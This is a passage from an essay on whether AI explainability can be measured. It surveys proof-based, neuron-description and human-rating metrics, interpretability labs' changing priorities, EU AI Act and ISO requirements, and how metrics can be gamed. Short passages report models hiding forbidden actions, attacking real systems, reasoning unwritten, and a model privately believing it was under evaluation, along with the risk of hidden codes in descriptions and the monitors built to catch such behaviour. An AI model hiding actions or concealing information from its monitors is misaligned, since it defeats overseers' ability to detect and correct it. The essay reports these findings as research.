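Understanding how a network works can also make it easier to prove that the network is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses this to grade explanations of very small transformers trained to pick out the largest number in a list.

Suppose each list has four numbers from 1 to 64. Running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. Suppose a researcher then finds that the network attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified version of the argument, she could check how strongly the network favours the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and whether it copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. This takes far less computing, but she has to allow for the worst case wherever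 her explanation is only approximate, so she might only be able to prove an accuracy of at least 90% when the true figure is 99%.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program called a verifier takes the model's weights and an explanation and returns a lower limit on the model's accuracy over a given dataset. An explanation counts as simpler if proving this limit takes less computation, and as more faithful if the limit is closer to the true accuracy. The method can grade explanations from many sources.

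Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter limits. Proof length is therefore one of the few measures that depend on whether an explanation is correct. A false explanation would normally lead to a long proof or a weak limit, even if it sounded convincing.

Proof length still doesn't give a single score, because simplicity and faithfulness conflict here too. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every model. A model's accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes it makes, and a short proof may be hard to read. The experiments showed that understanding a model helps to shorten proofs about it, but they didn't show that people understand a model better when its proof is shorter.

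Larger networks are a serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies, even though they worked with one-layer models that lacked the neuron layers found in normal language models. Their main difficulty was that small errors accumulated, with no pattern that a proof could use. If an explanation leaves 100 errors of up to 0.01 each, a worst-case proof must allow for a total of 1. If each error were 0.01 with a random sign, the total would typically be about 0.1. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could use arguments about typical cases, which would be shorter but would give up the guarantee.

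It is also unclear what accuracy would mean in a proof about a language model, because most sentences have many acceptable continuations, whereas finding the largest number in a list has one correct answer.

### Predicting activity from a written explanation

The fourth measure is closest to simulatability. A language model looks at passages that make a neuron fire and writes a short description, such as "mentions of Colorado". A second language model uses the description to predict how the neuron will respond to other text. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

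In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI interpretability startup Goodfire applied tests of this kind to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the first test, a judge model used a description of a neuron to distinguish passages that made it fire from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Random text is an easy comparison, because a broad description like "American places" might work almost as well as a precise one like "Colorado". The 95% figure could also mislead someone who wanted to use the description to detect passages that make the neuron fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six of the flagged passages would make the neuron fire.

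The second test was harder. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activity with values that the judge had predicted from the description. The score is

recovery = (loss with neuron off − loss with predicted activity) / (loss with neuron off − lowest loss the test allows)

The predicted activity reversed 73% of the damage. This result covers only a neuron's strongest activity, but that activity seems to account for most of its influence. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each input raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would probably not be possible with vague descriptions.

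These tests work on networks of realistic size, where circuit size and proof length have not yet worked. But language models read the descriptions in these tests, and Poché and colleagues found shortcuts in automated simulatability tests, so a person may not learn the same thing from a description as a model does.

The scores also vary widely with the method. Nick Cammarata began a 2023 OpenAI project that tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He later returned to the question at Goodfire with newer tools. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives figures for the 2023 project and for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his new estimate for GPT-2 XL.

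| Model | Year of study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. The first two rows matter most for a metric because GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The score rose because the tools improved and the criterion changed, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the debate, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

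The criterion depends on what someone accepts as one meaning. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as a standard example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped outlines that also responds to fox faces and some flames. Under that description, the neuron has one meaning instead of two. Another neuron, in a language model, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Analysts could disagree about whether that neuron has one meaning with an offshoot or two meanings.

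Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda also worries that explaining some of what a neuron does may not explain all of it, because the neuron might do something quite different in combination with another. Cammarata says his percentages depend on how much weak activity he counts and on what he treats as one thing. He regards a single "cleanliness" score as a rough pointer, not something to optimise, and included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

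A newer method scores descriptions of whole patterns of activity instead of single neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt pattern is to the original, the better the pair scores.

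The score does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could develop a code in which odd word choices carried information that no reader would notice. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in three Claude models, the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. They also checked their case studies with other methods. In one, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated when it had not said so. The encouraging evidence about the tool comes from these checks rather than from the reconstruction score.

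### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had long been one of the main supporters of explaining networks completely, but in December 2026 it announced a different emphasis. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

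Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. An investigator needs to know what the model was responding to when it acted, but often doesn't need to understand the rest of the network.

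Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. It moved from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly.

A metric that requires a complete description therefore cannot yet score any of the most capable models. Researchers could compute it for the parts they have explained, but those parts are not a fair sample. In a 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread article, Anthropic estimated that its circuit diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If the average diagram were smaller for a new model than for its predecessor, the new model might be simpler, or the method might have started to fail on the new model's more complicated behaviour.

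Complete description may still be possible despite the change of priorities. Several of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency, and Cammarata's results suggest that networks may be more orderly than researchers had assumed. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, description length would be high for every capable model and would be of little use in identifying which one people could oversee.

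Tools that produce text can also be scored by how much they help someone with a particular job. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their descriptions to AI agents asked to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Scores like these depend on both the model and the tool, so a better tool would raise the score of an unchanged model.

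Developers can still compare how explainable models are if they keep the method and purpose fixed. Lindsey cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI did not need a complete description of either network to make that comparison, but the comparison covers only one kind of explanation and one use for it.

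## What would a successful metric have to satisfy?

Requirements for a metric of explainability come from measurement theory, philosophy and law. Measurement theory developed mainly in psychology, education and political science, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) presents it as a way to judge whether an evaluation is valid and reliable.

### A stated property on a known scale

If a bank reports an explainability score of 0.7 for a loan model, readers can't interpret the score unless the bank explains what it measures. For example, it could mean that loan officers who study the model for ten minutes correctly predict 70% of its decisions on new applications. This definition specifies the audience and the task, so another bank could repeat the test.

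People also need to know which comparisons a number allows. Times are on a ratio scale, so if officers need 10 seconds to work out a decision by Model A and 30 seconds for one by Model B, the decision by Model B takes three times as long. A ranking of Models A, B and C would be only ordinal, so it would give their order but not how far apart they are.

Researchers often average such rankings anyway. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and sparsity. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers changed all of them. They combined the ratings into a compliance score for each of several provisions of the European Union's AI Act. In these scores, a rating of 5 counts as 1, a 4 as 0.8, and so on down to 0.2 for a 1.

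For the provision on explaining decisions to the people they affect, two methods that express explanations as rules, Anchors and RuleSHAP, score 0.68 and 0.67. If a rating of 3 counted as 0.65 instead of 0.6 and nothing else changed, their order would reverse, with RuleSHAP at 0.70 and Anchors at 0.69. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are ordinal, so the ratings provide no basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.65. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the rankings, but they did not vary the values of the ratings.

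### Repeatability

A repeatable metric gives nearly the same result when someone measures the same thing again. Anyone who counts Model A's leaves will get 3. Human ratings are less repeatable. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, about 24 people rated each explanation. They agreed little with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable.

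Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If r is the reliability of one person's rating, from 0 to 1, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k people:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single rating had a reliability of 0.05, the average of 24 ratings would have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of 100 would have 0.84. A bank could therefore get a repeatable score by recruiting enough raters. But averaging does not remove errors that all raters share, such as a preference for confident wording.

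Scores that software computes can also vary. Wang and Shao's formula gives Model C a score of 18 or 174, depending on how a programmer codes the same network.

### Construct validity

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes three kinds of evidence for construct validity:

- *Content*: the metric covers the whole property. A count of features would miss the way Model C's inputs interact.
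- *Criterion*: the metric predicts an outcome that matters, such as how many wrongly declined applications officers find.
- *Convergent and discriminant*: the metric agrees with other measures of understanding and does not simply track something else, such as how much people like a chart.

Discriminant evidence seems especially hard to get from questionnaires. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, used six scales of explanation quality from earlier research. Each scale was internally consistent (reliability of 0.71 to 0.88 out of 1), but answers overlapped so much that the scales failed a test of whether they measured six different things. The researchers kept the scales separate because earlier work treats the concepts as distinct, but they call differences between them provisional. Similarly, in *Do Metrics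 for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, one underlying factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in five kinds of rating.

People's ratings already come close to a single number, but that number may not work as a unified metric because it describes perceived quality, which may not reflect understanding.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) says that the designers of some existing questionnaires put brevity ahead of validity. Its own questionnaire went through more thorough statistical validation, but it measures only how well people understand the features a model uses. A bank could use it to find out whether applicants know what "average age of accounts" means before building an explanation around that feature, which the bank couldn't learn by counting the model's features.

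### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, such as "warm" with temperature. In *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2022) use his three main criteria for explication to describe what a metric should measure in a piece of information. In their version, *similarity* is how many relevant aspects the information covers and in how much detail, *exactness* is how clear and pertinent it is, and *fruitfulness* is how useful it is for producing explanations. They found only two metrics that covered all three criteria, one of which was DoX, Sovrano and Vitali's count of the questions a text answers.

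The criteria also apply to the metrics themselves, because a metric of explainability replaces a vague concept with an exact one. To satisfy similarity, a metric must mostly agree with ordinary judgement. If it rated Model C as easier for loan officers than Model A, it would be measuring something other than explainability. A metric could still correct some judgements, just as a thermometer shows that a metal handle is no colder than a wooden one in the same room.

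A score is exact if the rules for calculating it leave analysts little room to disagree. It is fruitful if people can draw further conclusions from it, such as how much time officers will need or whether a shorter explanation would help them. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, has an exact definition and has led to many theorems. But a lending rule that looks up a digit of π has low Kolmogorov complexity, so the measure does badly on similarity.

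Carnap's three criteria do not include truth. Sovrano and colleagues treat truth and explainability as complementary, because a false explanation can be good in other respects. So a metric that satisfied all three would still need a separate check on truth, as DoX does.

### Demands from the proposed AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues also studied the version of the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. They concluded that explainability had two purposes in it: to help people use a system correctly, and to help authorities check that the system complied with the law. They argue that a metric for these purposes needs at least four qualities:

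- *Risk-focused*: it shows how well explanations let someone assess risks to people's rights. For Model C, one such risk is that the age of an applicant's accounts acts as a stand-in for her own age.
- *Model-agnostic*: it works for every kind of system the law covers, including trees, linear scores and networks.
- *Goal-aware*: it adapts to the needs of different people, such as a loan officer and a regulator.
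- *Intelligible and accessible*: people can find out how it works and afford to use it. Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, add that a metric fails this demand if nobody can reproduce its results.

They found no metric that met all four requirements. Metrics that rely on human participants can work for any model and any goal, but the studies are expensive, which puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. DoX needs no participants, but Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that it is model-agnostic only if every explanation can be written in ordinary language.

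The objection about cost is weaker if one expensive study can validate a cheap metric that every company then uses. The legal analysis is also out of date in one respect, because the final Act gives people an explicit right to an explanation of how a system affected them, which the proposal did not.

### What law and standards require now

The AI Act's main provisions on explanation set no numerical measure, even after amendments in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Instructions for use must state a system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. For explanations, the instructions need only describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

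According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people significantly affected by certain high-risk AI systems have a new right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not define how clear or meaningful an explanation must be. BEUC, a consumer organisation, wants the EU to draft guidelines on this (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

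Credit assessment is one of the high-risk uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The obligations for such systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. EU data-protection law already requires some form of explanation for automated decisions, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites a 2025 ruling on this by the EU's highest court.

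The AI Act largely leaves its technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies were still writing in mid-2026. Once the EU has published references to these standards, a company that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The standards seem unlikely to include a numerical measure of explainability. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) expects even the standards on accuracy to concentrate on procedure and leave the difficult choices to developers, because EU standards usually avoid settling questions of value. Explainability involves at least as many such questions as accuracy does.

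The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page offers another possible route. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could be read to include explainability, though the paragraph does not mention it.

International standards also offer guidance rather than a score. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification on explainability, is meant to describe methods and advise on when to use them, and it includes a clause on evaluation. An ISO/IEC draft defines explainability by whether a system enables "a given human audience" to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. By that definition, a number that ignored the audience would be incomplete. According to Sovrano and colleagues, an older ISO/IEC report, TR 24028 (2020), names continuity, consistency and selectivity as key measurements of explanation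 quality but does not make them a general measure of explainability.

### What a compliant measure would document

The ISO/IEC 25000 series on software quality provides a way to define new measures. Kuwajima and Ishikawa explain that it divides quality into characteristics and sub-characteristics and measures these with formulas. For example, one measure of reliability is operating time divided by the number of failures. In 2019 they proposed adding explainability as a sub-characteristic.

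Trenta, in *ISO/IEC 25000 and AI Product Quality Measurement Perspectives*, works out what a compliant measure of explainability would look like. In one example, a bank's system rejects a company's loan application, and Shapley values show how much each financial indicator contributed. The documentation would have to record:

- the general method, such as a neural network or a decision tree
- the specific algorithm and its parameters
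- the code library
- the training data and training process
- the range of cases for which the measure is valid

The last item matters because the explanation comes from a simpler model that works only for cases similar to the one it explains. If the training data included no shipping companies, the bank could not assume the measure applied to them.

This level of detail would make results easier to reproduce, but it leads away from a unified metric. Trenta argues that general measures would be hard to use and not comparable, and that the field therefore needs separate measures and benchmarks for thousands of combinations of task, algorithm and dataset. The Shapley values are also a list, with one number for each feature. They are the explanation itself and do not show whether anyone at the bank or the company understands it.

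### Resistance to gaming

If regulators rewarded low complexity scores, developers would look for the easiest way to lower them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* treats the consequences of using a measurement as part of its validity, so a metric that works in the laboratory could stop being valid once money depended on it.

Feature counts are easy to manipulate by merging features, as in the "creditworthiness" example. A bank could calculate a "risk index" from Model B's five inputs in a separate program and give the model only the index. This would cut the count from five to one without changing any decision.

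Interaction strength, the share of a model's variation that separate feature effects miss, is harder to manipulate, but it can still be done. Suppose a model multiplies income by account age and approves an application if the product exceeds a cut-off. If the two features are positive and independent, and each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the interaction strength is 1/3. A developer could replace the product and the cut-off with their logarithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the interaction strength would fall to zero. The decisions would not change, but an officer would have to add logarithms instead of multiplying two numbers.

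Other candidate metrics have similar weaknesses. Rewarding short programs would encourage cryptic code. A developer could lower a circuit-size score by choosing easier tasks, or lower Lalor and Guo's learning-effort score by claiming that users already know more operations. Dembinsky and colleagues found more than 400 metrics, so a developer free to choose among them could pick the one that gives the best score.

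The compliance score from Sovrano and colleagues rewards disclosing a weakness over hiding it. A method gets zero for any required property that its documentation does not mention, while even the lowest rating earns 0.2. The score does not guard against exaggerated claims.

Tests with readers are more robust because the risk index would not help officers predict decisions that depend on the five original inputs. But a bank could still choose easy applications for the test or coach the officers who take it. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing both the applications and the officers.

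### Requirements that conflict

Giving one score for all audiences conflicts with showing how well each audience understands an explanation. Suppose loan officers correctly predict 85% of a model's decisions and applicants predict 55%, for an average of 70%. The bank then rewrites the explanation in technical language. Officers improve to 95% and applicants fall to 50%, so the average rises to 72.5% even though the explanation is worse for applicants. Separate scores would show the change, but the bank would no longer have a single number.

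The AI Act contains a similar conflict. Sovrano and colleagues read it as calling for sparse explanations for affected people and detailed technical documentation for authorities. Anchors scores highest on complexity for the first purpose, and decision trees score highest for the second. A metric that always rewarded brevity would be wrong for the documentation.

Resistance to gaming can also conflict with sensitivity to presentation. A metric that depended only on a model's decisions could not be gamed with the risk index or the logarithms. But it would also ignore how a rule is written, so the odd-number rule would get the same score whether it was written as a sentence or as a tree. Publishing exactly how a metric works would also show developers how to exploit it. Regulators could publish the method and keep the test cases secret.

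### The candidates compared

The tables below apply six requirements to the main candidates. "Functional decomposition" refers to Molnar and colleagues' three measures of a model's behaviour. Each candidate has an explicit definition of what it counts, and none is risk-focused, so the tables leave out those two requirements. The scale column is about explainability itself. One tree can have twice as many leaves as another without necessarily being twice as difficult to understand.

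| Candidate | Known scale | Repeatable | Valid for human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size counts | Partly met: exact for parts, unknown for difficulty | Met: the same model and counting rule give the same result | Partly met: they predict time and ratings better than correct answers |
| Functional decomposition | Partly met: exact for variation in outputs, unknown for difficulty | Partly met: results depend on the data | Not met: no tests with readers |
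| Kolmogorov complexity | Partly met: exact in bits, unknown for difficulty | Not met: no general way to compute it | Not met: short programs can be very hard to follow |
| Cognitive functional complexity | Not met: the weights may show only order | Partly met: depends on how the programmer writes the model | Not met: evidence covers a variant, on ordinary code |
| Chunk and learning-effort scores | Not met: most weights and exponents are uncalibrated | Partly met: analysts can group chunks differently | Partly met: Abdul and colleagues used reading times, but most scores are untested |
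| Circuit size | Partly met: exact for connections, unknown for difficulty | Partly met: depends on the pruning software | Not met: no test of whether other people find smaller circuits easier |

The remaining requirements concern how widely people could use each candidate and how well it would withstand incentives to cheat.

| Candidate | Model-agnostic | Sensitive to audience and task | Hard to game |
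|---|---|---|---|
| Size counts | Not met: leaves and weights are not comparable | Not met: one count for everyone | Not met: developers can merge features |
| Functional decomposition | Partly met: needs a fixed list of meaningful features | Not met: describes only the model and data | Partly met: rewriting code has no effect, but rescaling the output can |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Met: applies to any computable function | Not met: ignores what readers know | Partly met: rewriting cannot change the true value, but analysts have only upper limits |
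| Cognitive functional complexity | Partly met: scores any program but misses what a network has learned | Not met: the same weights for every reader | Not met: developers can move rules from code into data |
| Chunk and learning-effort scores | Partly met: some need rules, graphs or named features | Partly met: some include users' knowledge or preferences | Not met: developers can relabel chunks or overstate what users know |
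| Circuit size | Not met: applies only to networks | Not met: varies with the network's task, not the reader's | Not met: developers can choose easier tasks or larger units |
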